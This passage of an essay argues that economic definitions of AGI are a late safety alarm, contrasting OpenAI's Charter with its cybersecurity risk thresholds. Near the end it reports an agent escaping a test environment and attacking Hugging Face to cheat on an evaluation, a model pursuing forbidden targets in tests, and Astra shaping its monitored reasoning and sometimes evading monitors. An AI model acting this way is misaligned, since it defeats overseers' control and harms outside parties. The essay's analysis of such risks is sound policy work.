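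Altman's complaint is partly right, because the Charter leaves a great deal open. But OpenAI wrote the Charter and could fill the gaps. It could publish a pass mark for the test of professional work it already has.

The other large labs don't define AGI by paid work. Fletcher and Vu Khan quote Google DeepMind describing it in 2025 as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". They also quote Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, who writes that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. His own stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control.

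Anthropic's leaders mostly avoid the term AGI. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it imprecise in a 2024 essay and said he preferred "powerful AI". Ben Mann, a co-founder, prefers "transformative AI". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has suggested that AGI may already be here by some standards, since Claude can write code about as well as Anthropic's best engineers.

Fletcher and Vu Khan call such definitions political instruments because they draw attention to some abilities and make a company's business model look legitimate. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the people who offer them. They also see the term as a way to escape accountability while collecting investment and public money.

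OpenAI and Anthropic both have commercial motives for their claims. OpenAI sells models, and Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era at the launch of one. Siegler thinks Brockman was simply using a marketing term for marketing, and criticises OpenAI for being flippant about a word that makes people expect the world to change overnight. OpenAI has also had less to lose by talking about AGI since April 2026, because such talk no longer affects its contract with Microsoft. Anthropic sells a great deal of AI for programming, so its product looks good when compared with the company's best programmers.

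Playing down the term "AGI" can also be convenient for OpenAI, because doing so makes it harder to hold the company to promises that depend on the term, such as its Charter's commitment to stop competing with a careful rival.

Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender published a book against AI hype a few weeks before their article. The paper on SAI recommends world models, which predict how a situation will develop, as a promising route, and LeCun has founded a company to build them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, many of whom work at universities, suggest spreading computing power more evenly across research goals, which would help university researchers. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer claims that an outsider can check, whoever makes them.

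By that standard, "AGI" in any of these senses is a poor way to tell the public what is coming. A bookkeeper who hears that the AGI era has begun can't tell whether to retrain. It would help her more to hear that a lab expects its next model to do 24 of the 40 hours of work in a bookkeeper's week, with no more checking than a colleague's work gets, and to see the test results behind that forecast. A lab can use the economic definition to make such forecasts, but only if it reports results for each occupation instead of waiting to announce that its models can do most economically valuable work overall.

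### Why AGI is a late alarm

A lab could also use the definition to decide when to become more careful. The main objection is that AI can become dangerous long before it can do most paid work, and Astra is a clear example.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has separate thresholds for each danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

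A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general aim. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

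At the time, AI agents still failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A rule that applied only once AI could do half of all paid work would have placed no duties on OpenAI.

Earlier ratings show the same pattern. "High" is the level below Critical.

| Date | OpenAI's rating | Best automation rate published around that time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | High for biological and chemical dangers (ChatGPT agent) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
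| February 2026 | High for cybersecurity, for the first time | 4% |
| September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity (Astra) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Lowering the economic threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The United States has roughly 180,000 information security analysts, about 0.1% of all jobs. A system that could do all of their work and nothing else would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, but would score close to zero on an economic test. A threshold low enough to include it would also include harmless software that automates a small amount of invoicing. Nobody has a legal job making biological weapons, so the ability to make them wouldn't count at all on an economic test.

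Defenders of the Charter can fairly reply that OpenAI doesn't use AGI for this purpose, since the Preparedness Framework worked without the term. But the Charter ties one safety promise to AGI, and the word has drawn attention away from the more serious label. On 3 September, *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, and Brockman spoke of the AGI era the same day. Only the Critical rating had practical consequences. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation.

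The wording of the Critical threshold isn't much more precise than the Charter's, since "many" and "hardened" leave as much room for argument as "most". The threshold is workable because OpenAI announced the possible danger when it couldn't rule it out. Anthropic similarly strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Doubt led to more caution in both cases, but it has no effect with AGI, because the duties start only when somebody is sure enough to declare it.

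Models can also cause harm before they reach a separate threshold. In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, an agent running on two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. When it later recreated the situation without the usual safeguards, its GPT-5.6 Sol model went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

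Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that the safeguards are good enough. Some of Astra's monitoring works by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol can. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides when to release the model. It released Astra 27 days after its first warning. An outside body with access to unreleased models would make such ratings easier to trust.

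Paid work is the right measure for one danger, which is that AI gradually takes over people's jobs. Thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons can't detect this, because AI can replace workers without helping anyone carry out an attack. A lab could add a threshold for work and commit to specific duties when a model reaches it. For example, if the lab found in tests that a new model could take over a third of the paid hours in an occupation, it would have to publish the results before release and notify the government. Governments would need that notice to plan retraining because, as Brynjolfsson points out, companies underinvest in retraining workers who can then leave for a competitor.
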